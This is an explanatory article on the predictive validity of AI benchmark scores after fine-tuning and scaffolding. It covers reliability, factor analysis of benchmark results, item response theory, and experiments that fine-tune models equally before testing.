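# Predictive validity of AI capability evaluations after fine-tuning and scaffolding

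## What a benchmark score is meant to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by researchers to compare AI models. The tasks may be multiple-choice physics questions, short programs to write, or bugs to fix in a real software project, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Public benchmarks are popular partly because anyone can repeat the test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, so they treat a model that scores well on mathematics problems as one that can reason mathematically.

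That reading becomes harder to defend once someone has worked to raise the score. Suppose a model repairs 40 of 100 software faults. Its developer might raise that to 60 by training it for a week on faults of the same kind, or by leaving the model alone and giving it better software for opening files and running tests. The second route is well documented. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how SWE-agent, an early coding system, substantially improved results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, by redesigning the interface between model and computer without changing the model.

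Either way, the score of 60 accurately records how the model did on the test, but it is less clear what the score shows about the model's ability. The model may have become a better programmer, or better only at repairs of this type, or it may have had the ability all along and lacked the means to show it. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that when people infer a capability from a score, they already rely on some theory of what being capable at the task means. These three explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do next, which researchers can check.

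### Fine-tuning, scaffolds and elicitation

Adaptation is any change that fits a model to a task. One form is fine-tuning, or further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A trainer can fine-tune a model on examples, such as several thousand medical questions with good answers, to make similar answers more likely. A trainer can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers. For instance, the model attempts a programming problem many times, an automatic test checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely.

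A scaffold is the software around a model that manages its context (the text the model reads before it produces anything), its tools and its steps, without changing its weights. Some developers call it a harness. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains one such program, Codex CLI, a coding assistant that runs on the user's own machine. He follows it through a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

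1. Build the context. The scaffold assembles standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request.
2. Call the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it asks for a command that prints the README file.
3. Run the tool. The scaffold executes the command; the model only proposed it.
4. Store the result. The scaffold appends the command and its output to the context, then calls the model again, which can now take the file into account.
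5. Stop. When the model returns a message with no tool request in it, the loop ends and control goes back to the user.

Each step involves choices that can change a score. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task may need hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length. If a scaffold discards a detail the model needs later, the model could fail a task it would have finished in another scaffold. Guo and colleagues therefore treat an agent as a pairing of model and scaffold, and they list six functions for the scaffold: presenting observations, managing context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, keeping records, and checking the work. A score from such a test measures the model and scaffold together, though testing enough combinations of the two can show how much of the variation in scores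 is associated with each.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best possible performance. The simplest example is a prompt that asks for the reasoning before the answer. A model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong when it answers immediately may get it right when it writes out its reasoning first, without having learned anything new. As Guo and colleagues point out, prompting changes how a task is presented to the model and cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

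Elicitation is defined by its purpose, however, so an evaluator can use a scaffold or fine-tuning for it as well as a prompt. A few hundred training examples might teach a model the answer format that a benchmark expects, which is elicitation in the ordinary sense, or they might teach it some of the subject. Both raise the score, so a higher score alone doesn't show which happened. Developers also now train models directly to plan and use tools, so a model can do some of the work that used to require a scaffold.

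### Validity, criterion and reliability

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of people, and the vocabulary comes from them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a study in which an investigator gives a test, separately measures what he wants to predict (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two. If he measures the criterion some time after the test, the correlation shows the test's predictive validity. If he measures both at about the same time, it shows concurrent validity. Work on AI often uses "predictive validity" for both.

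Their example is an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. He cares only whether the score predicts something about the job. If it does, the test has served his purpose, even if nobody knows why the score is predictive.

Predictive validity is therefore a modest claim. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. The whole finding is that number, plus a description of the students and the conditions. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires other kinds of evidence to rule out rival explanations, since the test might measure academic ambition instead. This larger claim is a matter of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine learning and language processing conferences, defines construct validity for benchmarks as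 the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it should measure. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports the review's finding that 53.4% of the benchmarks came with at least some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparisons between models.

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. Nobody can therefore certify a benchmark as valid once and for all. A score of 60 might support the claim that a model can repair the kind of faults the benchmark contains, in the scaffold used for the test, but give almost no support to the claim that it could do a programmer's job.

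Reliability is a different property. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines it as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement, and notes that no definition of a replication is correct for every purpose, so the investigator has to choose one. For an AI model, a replication might mean running the same questions again (models produce somewhat different output each time), using new questions of the same type, rewording the questions, or using another reasonable scaffold. A score that hardly changes when the same questions are rerun may change a good deal under another scaffold, so a claim that a benchmark is reliable is of little use unless it specifies the kind of replication.

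An unreliable score cannot predict much because part of it is noise, but even a perfectly reliable score can mislead. Messick gives the example of a sight-reading test in which the performer already knows the piece. She would play it well every time, so her high score would be consistent, but it would not measure how well she reads unfamiliar music. More generally, Lee and Harris state that systematic bias can lower validity without affecting reliability. Fine-tuning a model on tasks that resemble the test is an obvious way to introduce this kind of error.

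A little notation shows where the error can hide. The oldest model of test scores, as Jo and Wilson set it out, is

φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε a random error that averages zero and has no correlation with θ. They argue that AI systems break this assumption, because changes in wording, settings and surroundings shift performance systematically. Their fuller version for a single test item i is

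φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here, s is the shift due to how the item is phrased, r the shift due to settings such as how random the output is, and g the shift due to context, such as standing instructions. Repeating the test many times averages away only ε. A scaffold most naturally enters through g, so the average of a thousand runs in one scaffold will be very precise but still include that scaffold's effect. Fine-tuning is harder to place because it may raise θ or may mostly suit the model to the phrasing in s, and we can't distinguish these effects from the score alone.

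*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) is a classic criterion study of language models. It compared the scores of 23 models from six families on four well-known common-sense tests with their results on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what someone falsely believes or recognising sarcasm. It also tested whether the common-sense scores improved on predictions from a model's size and its results on unrelated benchmarks. The scores helped consistently for two tasks, one on false beliefs and one on the plausibility of physical events. They were poor predictors of performance on the tasks about sarcasm and speakers' feelings, and for the remaining tasks the gains were smaller or depended on the metric.

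Some of that weakness may come from the criteria, since the task on feelings had only 31 items. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer what a score measures from its label. The models also had no task training or scaffold, which is the easy case for prediction.

### Three predictions from one score

When models can be fine-tuned or scaffolded, people use a benchmark score to predict three separate things, and evidence that it predicts one of them is not evidence that it predicts the others.

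At the earliest stage, a benchmark score from before adaptation is meant to predict performance after it. A hospital group that wants a model to summarise patient notes may be able to afford to fine-tune only one of five candidates, so it chooses the one that ranks highest on a leaderboard of untuned models. The choice is sound only if the models keep roughly the same order after fine-tuning. They may not, because a model with a middling score may gain more from the same training than the leader does. The criterion is each candidate's performance on the hospital's task after that training, which the hospital will never see for the four it rejected.

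Judging progress depends on something else, namely whether a score after adaptation predicts performance on other tasks. If a developer trains a model hard on competition mathematics and its score doubles, the public and the developer's rivals want to know whether mathematical ability has grown or only skill at competition problems. The criterion has to be tasks outside the training, and the answer will depend on how far outside they lie. (Many benchmarks rise and fall together across models, a pattern statisticians summarise as a general factor, but training aimed at one benchmark can loosen that tie.)

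Decisions about usefulness and risk need a third link, from either score to results in real work. Zhu notes that leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, and that leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. Scores on these benchmarks are easy to mistake for results in real work. Zhu's predictive test forecasts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, and the study explicitly excludes economic effects outside the test. A study designed this way can find that benchmark scores predict one another well without showing whether a firm that bought the model got more done.

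Real work is also hard to measure. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. Their example is a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the man straightened a desk blotter. Similarly, a manager's rating of an AI assistant, or a count of the code changes that a project accepted, may measure usefulness no better than the benchmark does, so either the score or the criterion could be at fault when they disagree.

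### Rankings and levels

A score can predict how several models will rank or how well each of them will do, and it can predict one accurately without predicting the other. If four models score 40, 35, 30 and 25 before fine-tuning and 80, 75, 70 and 65 after it, the early scores predict the later ranking exactly but are 40 points too low for every model. If four models score 73, 72, 71 and 70 before and 72, 73, 70 and 71 after, each early score is within a point of the later one, but the first two models have swapped ranks, and so have the last two.

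For agreement between orders, a common measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With no ties,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A rank correlation between models' benchmark ranking before adaptation and their ranking afterwards is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If a benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D before adaptation and the ranking afterwards is B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs of models keep their order and only A and B switch.

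| Pair | Ahead before | Ahead after | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | No |
| A and C | A | A | Yes |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | B | Yes |
| B and D | B | B | Yes |
| C and D | C | C | Yes |

Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6, or about 0.67.

With only four models, a tau of 0.67 or more would occur by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders produce it. A tau that high across forty models would be much less likely to occur by chance. Tau also gives a swap at the top of the ranking the same weight as a swap at the bottom. In this example the top two models are swapped, so a buyer who chose the model with the highest benchmark score would have chosen the wrong one.

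The kind of prediction that matters depends on the decision. The hospital group choosing a model to fine-tune needs only a ranking that is right at the top. Anyone measuring progress also needs the size of the gain. That gain is in the benchmark's own units, so a rise from 40 repaired faults to 60 does not mean that skill rose by half. A ranking is nearly useless for assessing risk. If a model comes third out of ten, an evaluator still can't tell whether it could carry out a damaging cyberattack, because all ten might be able to, or none.

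## How training can weaken or preserve the link between score and ability

Training can raise every model's score on a benchmark and leave their ranking as it was, or it can scramble the ranking. The outcome depends on which models get the training and how much each of them gains. A simple equation helps to separate the possibilities:

score = general ability + task-specific skill + preparation + noise

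General ability helps a model across many kinds of task. Task-specific skill is real but narrow. A model that has learned to fix bugs in Python web projects will probably fix the next such bug, even if it has improved at nothing else. Preparation is the points a model gains on a test without getting better at the work the test represents, perhaps because its training data contained the answers or its scaffold suits the test's quirks. Noise is random variation in the score between runs.

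A week of training on software faults could add to general ability, task-specific skill or preparation. In Jo and Wilson's notation, the first two together make up the true score θ, and preparation is one of the systematic shifts.

### Equal, proportional and unrelated preparation

If preparation adds 15 points to every model's score, the scores are all 15 points too high, but the ranking and the correlation between score and ability stay the same because the differences between scores don't change.

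More capable models may instead gain more from the same preparation. If preparation raises each model's score by half, scores of 60, 50 and 40 become 90, 75 and 60. The ranking stays the same, but a gap of 15 points now reflects the same difference in ability as a gap of 10 did before. The correlation with ability can rise slightly, because the differences due to ability have grown and the noise has not.

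Prediction suffers when preparation has nothing to do with ability. One developer drills its model on the benchmark's kind of question for a month, another doesn't bother, and the choice reflects marketing plans more than the quality of either model. To see how much damage this does, let ability have a variance of 1 across models and noise a variance of 0.25, with no task-specific skill and with all the terms independent. The correlation between score and ability is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Ability is the only thing the two have in common, so the covariance is 1 however much preparation varies, but the spread of scores grows:

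- no preparation: 1 / √(1 + 0.25) = 0.89
- unequal preparation with variance 1: 1 / √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.67

Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in scores that ability accounts for, which falls from 80% to 44%. If score and ability are jointly normal, Kendall's tau between them drops from about 0.70 to 0.46. The score would then rank a random pair of models correctly about 73% of the time, down from 85%.

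Giving every model the same amount of preparation brings the correlation back to 0.89, whether that amount is none or a great deal. In practice, an evaluator can't remove what a released model has already learned about a test, but can give all the models more of the same training until the differences in preparation shrink.

The independence assumption matters a good deal. If v is the variance of preparation and c is its covariance with ability, the correlation becomes

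r = (1 + c) / √(1 + v + 2c + 0.25)

| Preparation across models | v | c | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Unequal, somewhat greater for abler models | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Unequal, unrelated to ability | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unequal, somewhat greater for weaker models | 1 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

The bottom row would describe a market in which developers with weaker models try hardest to raise their leaderboard scores. The correlation also depends on the assumption about task-specific skill. If that skill varies between models with a variance of 0.5, the correlation reaches only 1/√1.75, or 0.76, even when all models are prepared equally, because the test partly measures something narrower than general ability.

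Training models on the same examples does not necessarily leave them equally prepared. The remedy is plausible because a model already prepared for the test may gain little from further training, but two unprepared models could still respond differently to the same examples. The variances here are all illustrative, and estimating real ones would require a measure of ability that preparation had not affected.

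### When equal scores mean different abilities

Adding 15 points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding them to only half the models can distort it. A prepared model with an ability worth 45 points would then score 60, the same as an unprepared model with an ability worth 60. Psychologists would say that such a test lacks measurement invariance, which requires that test takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. They use this property to check, for instance, whether a test is biased against non-native speakers. For AI models, the relevant groups are the prepared and the unprepared, and invariance means that the same score indicates the same ability in both.

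A test that lacks invariance can still rank models correctly within each group, but its ranking can be wrong when a leaderboard mixes the groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) argues that nobody can claim invariance for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, between models that developers have fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. The paper accepts that a leaderboard can still encourage healthy competition, but argues that true measurement requires more.

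The standard check in educational testing is for differential item functioning. The tester matches people from two groups on ability and then compares how the groups do on a particular question. If one group does better, the question probably measures something besides that ability.

The classical method requires groups of equal ability, and matching them is the hard part with AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) encounters this problem when comparing language versions of the same benchmark. The language of the questions changes how well the models perform overall, so it is unclear what equal ability would mean.

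Fine-tuning creates a similar difficulty. If training raised a model's chances on every question by about the same amount, a tester who matched models by total score would pair it with a more capable model that had not been prepared for the test. The check would find nothing wrong because the two would perform similarly on each question. The check works better when preparation is uneven, such as when a model has memorised answers to a fifth of the questions. To detect a uniform improvement, the tester would need a measure of ability from outside the test.

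### Why correlations fall among top models

The correlation between score and ability also depends on which models are compared. In the example above, ability had a variance of 1 across all models. If a buyer compares only leading models, whose abilities are closer together, the variance might be 0.25. The test and the amount of noise are unchanged, but the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.71 without preparation, and from 0.67 to 0.41 with unequal preparation.

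Choosing the leading models by their scores lowers the correlation further. A model can enter the top group through ability or through preparation, so the less able models in that group will tend to be the better prepared ones.

A weak correlation among the top ten models is poor evidence that a benchmark has stopped measuring ability. A benchmark that shows a strong correlation across five years of releases may still be unable to separate this month's two best models.

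### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can't observe general ability directly, so they look for it in correlations between scores on different benchmarks. Their main tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for tests of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that this method separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. The paper describes the analogy between models and human test takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

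The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes each model's list of scores as

x = Lf + e

where f is the model's standing on a few hidden factors, L holds the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor) and e is error specific to each benchmark. If one factor has large positive loadings on every benchmark, then one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the next such sum, and so on. It has no error term, so the quirks of a single benchmark can leak into its components.

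Most analyses find one dominant dimension in benchmark scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

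Other datasets give higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns summarises, found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% across 591 open models. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since they depend on the method and the choice of benchmarks.

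Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape, but it was interpretable. It gave positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that this fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents. A developer's choice of training targets can therefore show up in benchmark scores even when one dimension dominates them.

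The share of variance explained by the first component also changes with the sample of models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he split the models by period and used four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering.

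This looks like specialisation, and Krakauer interprets it that way, but the earlier period has eight models and the later one only four. With four models, even unrelated scores can produce a large first component. He says the sample can't confirm a second factor. The later models also scored near the ceiling on some benchmarks, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain.

The ADeLe team, which developed a method for rating what tasks demand, considers this instability a basic weakness of factor analysis for AI. If most models of a generation share an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains none of the variation among them, so the analysis won't extract it as a factor. This is less of a problem for psychologists because human abilities have a stable structure over time, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months.

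### Ability, size or shared training

Researchers disagree about what a dominant factor represents. It might be a real general ability, or it might largely reflect model size, since bigger models tend to do better at everything. Or it might arise because developers train for the same long list of skills.

Kearns tested whether model size explains why scores on different tasks are correlated. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning questions. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in a model), so size accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

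An ordinary factor analysis of his data gave one factor with 72% of the communal variance, meaning the variance that the factors account for together. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which works in three stages:

1. The logarithm of a model's size helps to predict its standing on several capabilities.
2. Those capabilities predict its subtask scores, with separate room for error in each subtask.
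3. The relation between capability and score follows an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens towards a perfect score.

This model spread the variance over three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single dominant factor. His own comparison casts doubt on that, because using the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The factor seems to have split because of the curve, not the correction for size. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor.

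Larger models may do better on many tasks because their size gave them more general ability. If so, an analyst who subtracts everything size can predict may be removing part of the ability they want to measure.

Shared training is harder to dismiss as an explanation for why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks, either of which could make scores move together.

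Under the score equation, preparation can make two benchmarks agree more closely while making both worse measures of ability. If the benchmarks have the same variances as before and independent noise, their scores correlate at 0.80 without preparation. If each model's preparation for one benchmark is unrelated to its preparation for the other, the correlation drops to 1/2.25, or 0.44. But if each developer prepares equally for both, the scores share both ability and preparation, so their correlation rises to 2/2.25, or 0.89, while each still correlates with ability at only 0.67. A factor analysis would then find a strong common factor made up of ability and preparation in equal parts.

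Epoch AI treats its Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

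### Testing a factor by what it predicts

A common factor can be useful whatever its cause, as long as it predicts results the analyst has not seen. Kearns withheld one subtask at a time, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask to predict the rest. His structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The large error for size alone is good evidence that the scores contain information that size does not.

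The evidence for an advantage over principal components is much weaker. The advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the total difference came from a single subtask on working out sequences of events. The "new benchmarks" in this test were other parts of BIG-Bench Hard, in the same multiple-choice format, so it was a fairly easy test of generalisation.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, judge methods of evaluating general ability by how well they predict a model's results on other tasks. They use this standard because a test of general ability has no obvious check, whereas an evaluator can compare scores on a test of one task, such as fixing software faults, with performance on that task. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks, and found that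 one factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

Their method relies on item response theory, which models each question separately. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Because questions differ in this way, two models with the same percentage correct can get different ability estimates, as Jo and Wilson note. Krumdick and colleagues added further abilities to the general one, so that a model could be better at some kinds of question than its overall level would suggest.

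They fitted this statistical model to the answers of 55 AI models and tested it on the remaining ten, repeating this with 20 random splits. The method selected 16 questions for each new AI model, one at a time, to be as informative as possible. From the answers, it predicted that model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. With 128 questions, the error fell below six.

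This result is impressive, but the 112 tasks were new only to the ten models under test. The other 55 models had already answered the questions, so the method had data on how hard each one was. A firm lacks that data for a task no model has attempted. The tasks were also mostly short and had clear right answers, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks with complex tool use may need abilities their data don't capture. They left models trained for extended reasoning out of the main analysis, though a small check with one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant loss of accuracy.

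Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead define the abilities in advance. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 written scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. An automated rater places each question on every scale. A question about a drug dose, for example, might require a moderate level of calculation and a high level of medical knowledge. The researchers then use a model's results to estimate how its chance of success changes with these demands, and from that predict its success on each new question. The scales describe the questions rather than how models rank against each other, so they don't shift when someone releases a better model.

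Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 models and 63 tasks. A common measure of such predictions is how often the method gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. They report values between 0.775 and 0.882 for new questions from familiar tasks, and between 0.732 and 0.851 for tasks the predictor had not seen. The drop was smaller than 0.05 for every model. They also found that their scales beat predictors that used the question text without such ratings, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

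The scales can also show how inaccurate a benchmark's label is. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the questions demanded. Its validity figure, which reflects how far the two overlap, was 40% for the best benchmark and zero for nine of them. Much of what these tests measure may therefore be skills other than the ones they are named for. The team is promoting its own method, and its choice of 18 scales affects the result, so the exact figures need independent checking.

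### Adapted models in these datasets

Whether the link between score and ability holds after fine-tuning depends partly on whether the data used to establish it included fine-tuned models. Nearly all released chat models have been fine-tuned, because developers train them to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on a narrow task is less common, and datasets differ in how many models trained this way they include.

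| Analysis | Models | Adaptation in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Released models with at least eight scores | Developers' own broad training; the models it names at both ends of the second component are general-purpose |
| Krakauer | 39 major releases | Developers' own training, including models trained for long reasoning |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models | Extensive, since most models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models |
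| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 models | Mostly general-purpose, with at least six specialists in mathematics or code |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models | Includes four models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 |

The thousands of adapted models in Kearns's data are variants of the same few base models, so they provide less evidence than thousands of independent cases would. They may resemble one another simply because of their common origin. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 to remove this kind of redundancy.

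Of the 65 models in Krumdick and colleagues' data, the hardest to predict from 16 questions was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained for mathematics. Allowing for several abilities instead of one greatly reduced the error for this model. This would be expected if narrow training had raised its mathematical results out of line with its other results. However, this is only one model, and Krumdick and colleagues did not compare it with its own earlier version.

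None of these analyses compares a set of models before and after the same narrow training, so a general factor in released models can't show what such training would do. If a model scores 50 on each of ten benchmarks and its developer then trains it on mathematics, raising that one score to 80, its average rises by three points. If the other nine scores haven't moved, an analyst who reads the higher average as greater general ability will expect too much of the model on those nine and too little on mathematics. The result may be different when every model gets the same fine-tuning for every test, since the resulting table of scores is close to one-dimensional.

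## Fine-tuning every model equally before the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first circulated in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test to even out preparation, and tried this on 56 models. They called the problem they wanted to correct "training on the test task".

Training on the test task means using any knowledge about a benchmark's kind of task during training. It is broader than contamination, where the training data includes the benchmark's own questions or answers. For example, MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark, so a developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has trained on MMLU's test task even if none of the questions come from MMLU.

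Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mix partly by benchmark performance. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a fast classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keeps only the tenth of the text that the classifier scores highest.

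Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider any of this cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban the training, and runners everywhere took it up.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

The 56 models are base models, pretrained but not separately trained to follow instructions, and range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split them into models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to mention these practices in their technical reports. They then compared the two groups' scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

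Newer models might score higher simply because developers spent more computing power on them. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. By this measure Llama 3 8B, a small model trained on 15 trillion tokens, is close to Llama 2 70B, a much larger one trained on 2 trillion. They then fitted the equation

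A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Below the threshold cₑ a model does no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes over the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which would be expected if newer models had already received similar training.

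They repeated the comparison with 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, and tested the base models on five harder benchmarks without changing the fine-tuning data.

| Benchmark and models | Gap before equal fine-tuning (points) | Size of gap afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base models | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, base models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, chat and instruction models | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, chat and instruction models | 15.4 | 2.7 |
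| GPQA (graduate-level science), base models | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning), base models | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, base models | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, base models | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics), base models | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap remained significant on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their training data suited these two tests less well. For example, MMLU-Pro offers ten answer choices per question, while most of the training questions offered four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four choices, the gap after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This experiment can't rule out that newer models are slightly better at hard material.

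A non-significant gap does not prove that two groups are equal. A separate analysis in the paper estimates how much newer models gain from anything other than training on the test task. The estimate is −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and zero on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU result is compatible with only a small difference, but the GSM8K result is compatible with a gap of about six points in either direction.

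The finding also applies only at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much models released after November 2023 had raised the best score available at each level of compute. After equal fine-tuning, that improvement was about a fifth or a sixth as large. Newer models trained with more compute can still be better, and smaller models that match older, larger ones are cheaper to run.

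### Does equal training remove unequal preparation?

Equal fine-tuning corrects for differences in earlier preparation only if preparation has diminishing returns. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explicitly assume that the fine-tuning is long enough that more of it would add almost nothing.

The researchers tested the method by recreating the problem in older models. They left one copy of each model alone and fine-tuned another for a single pass over the task data. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. The researchers then fine-tuned both sets of copies further, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Each pair of copies started as the same model, so only the initial fine-tuning can explain the first gap. This is good evidence that the method removes this kind of advantage, but it doesn't establish that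 two different models would respond equally to the same fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning settings could also have favoured older models. Fine-tuning initially lowered the accuracy of several models, most of them newer, and the researchers had to retrain those with smaller weight adjustments. To check for this, they gave each newer model the best of five settings on MMLU while older models kept their original ones. The estimated gap moved only from −0.5 points to +0.5.

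Another experiment, using ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), helps to identify what the newer models had learned. Both tests usually use a "cloze" format, which doesn't show the model the options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

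The questions were the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in both. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to cloze gave a matching result, with a gap of less than one point in the cloze format. Most of the newer models' lead on MMLU therefore seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge. If the benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge, that skill counts mostly as preparation in the score equation.

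### Scores before and after fine-tuning

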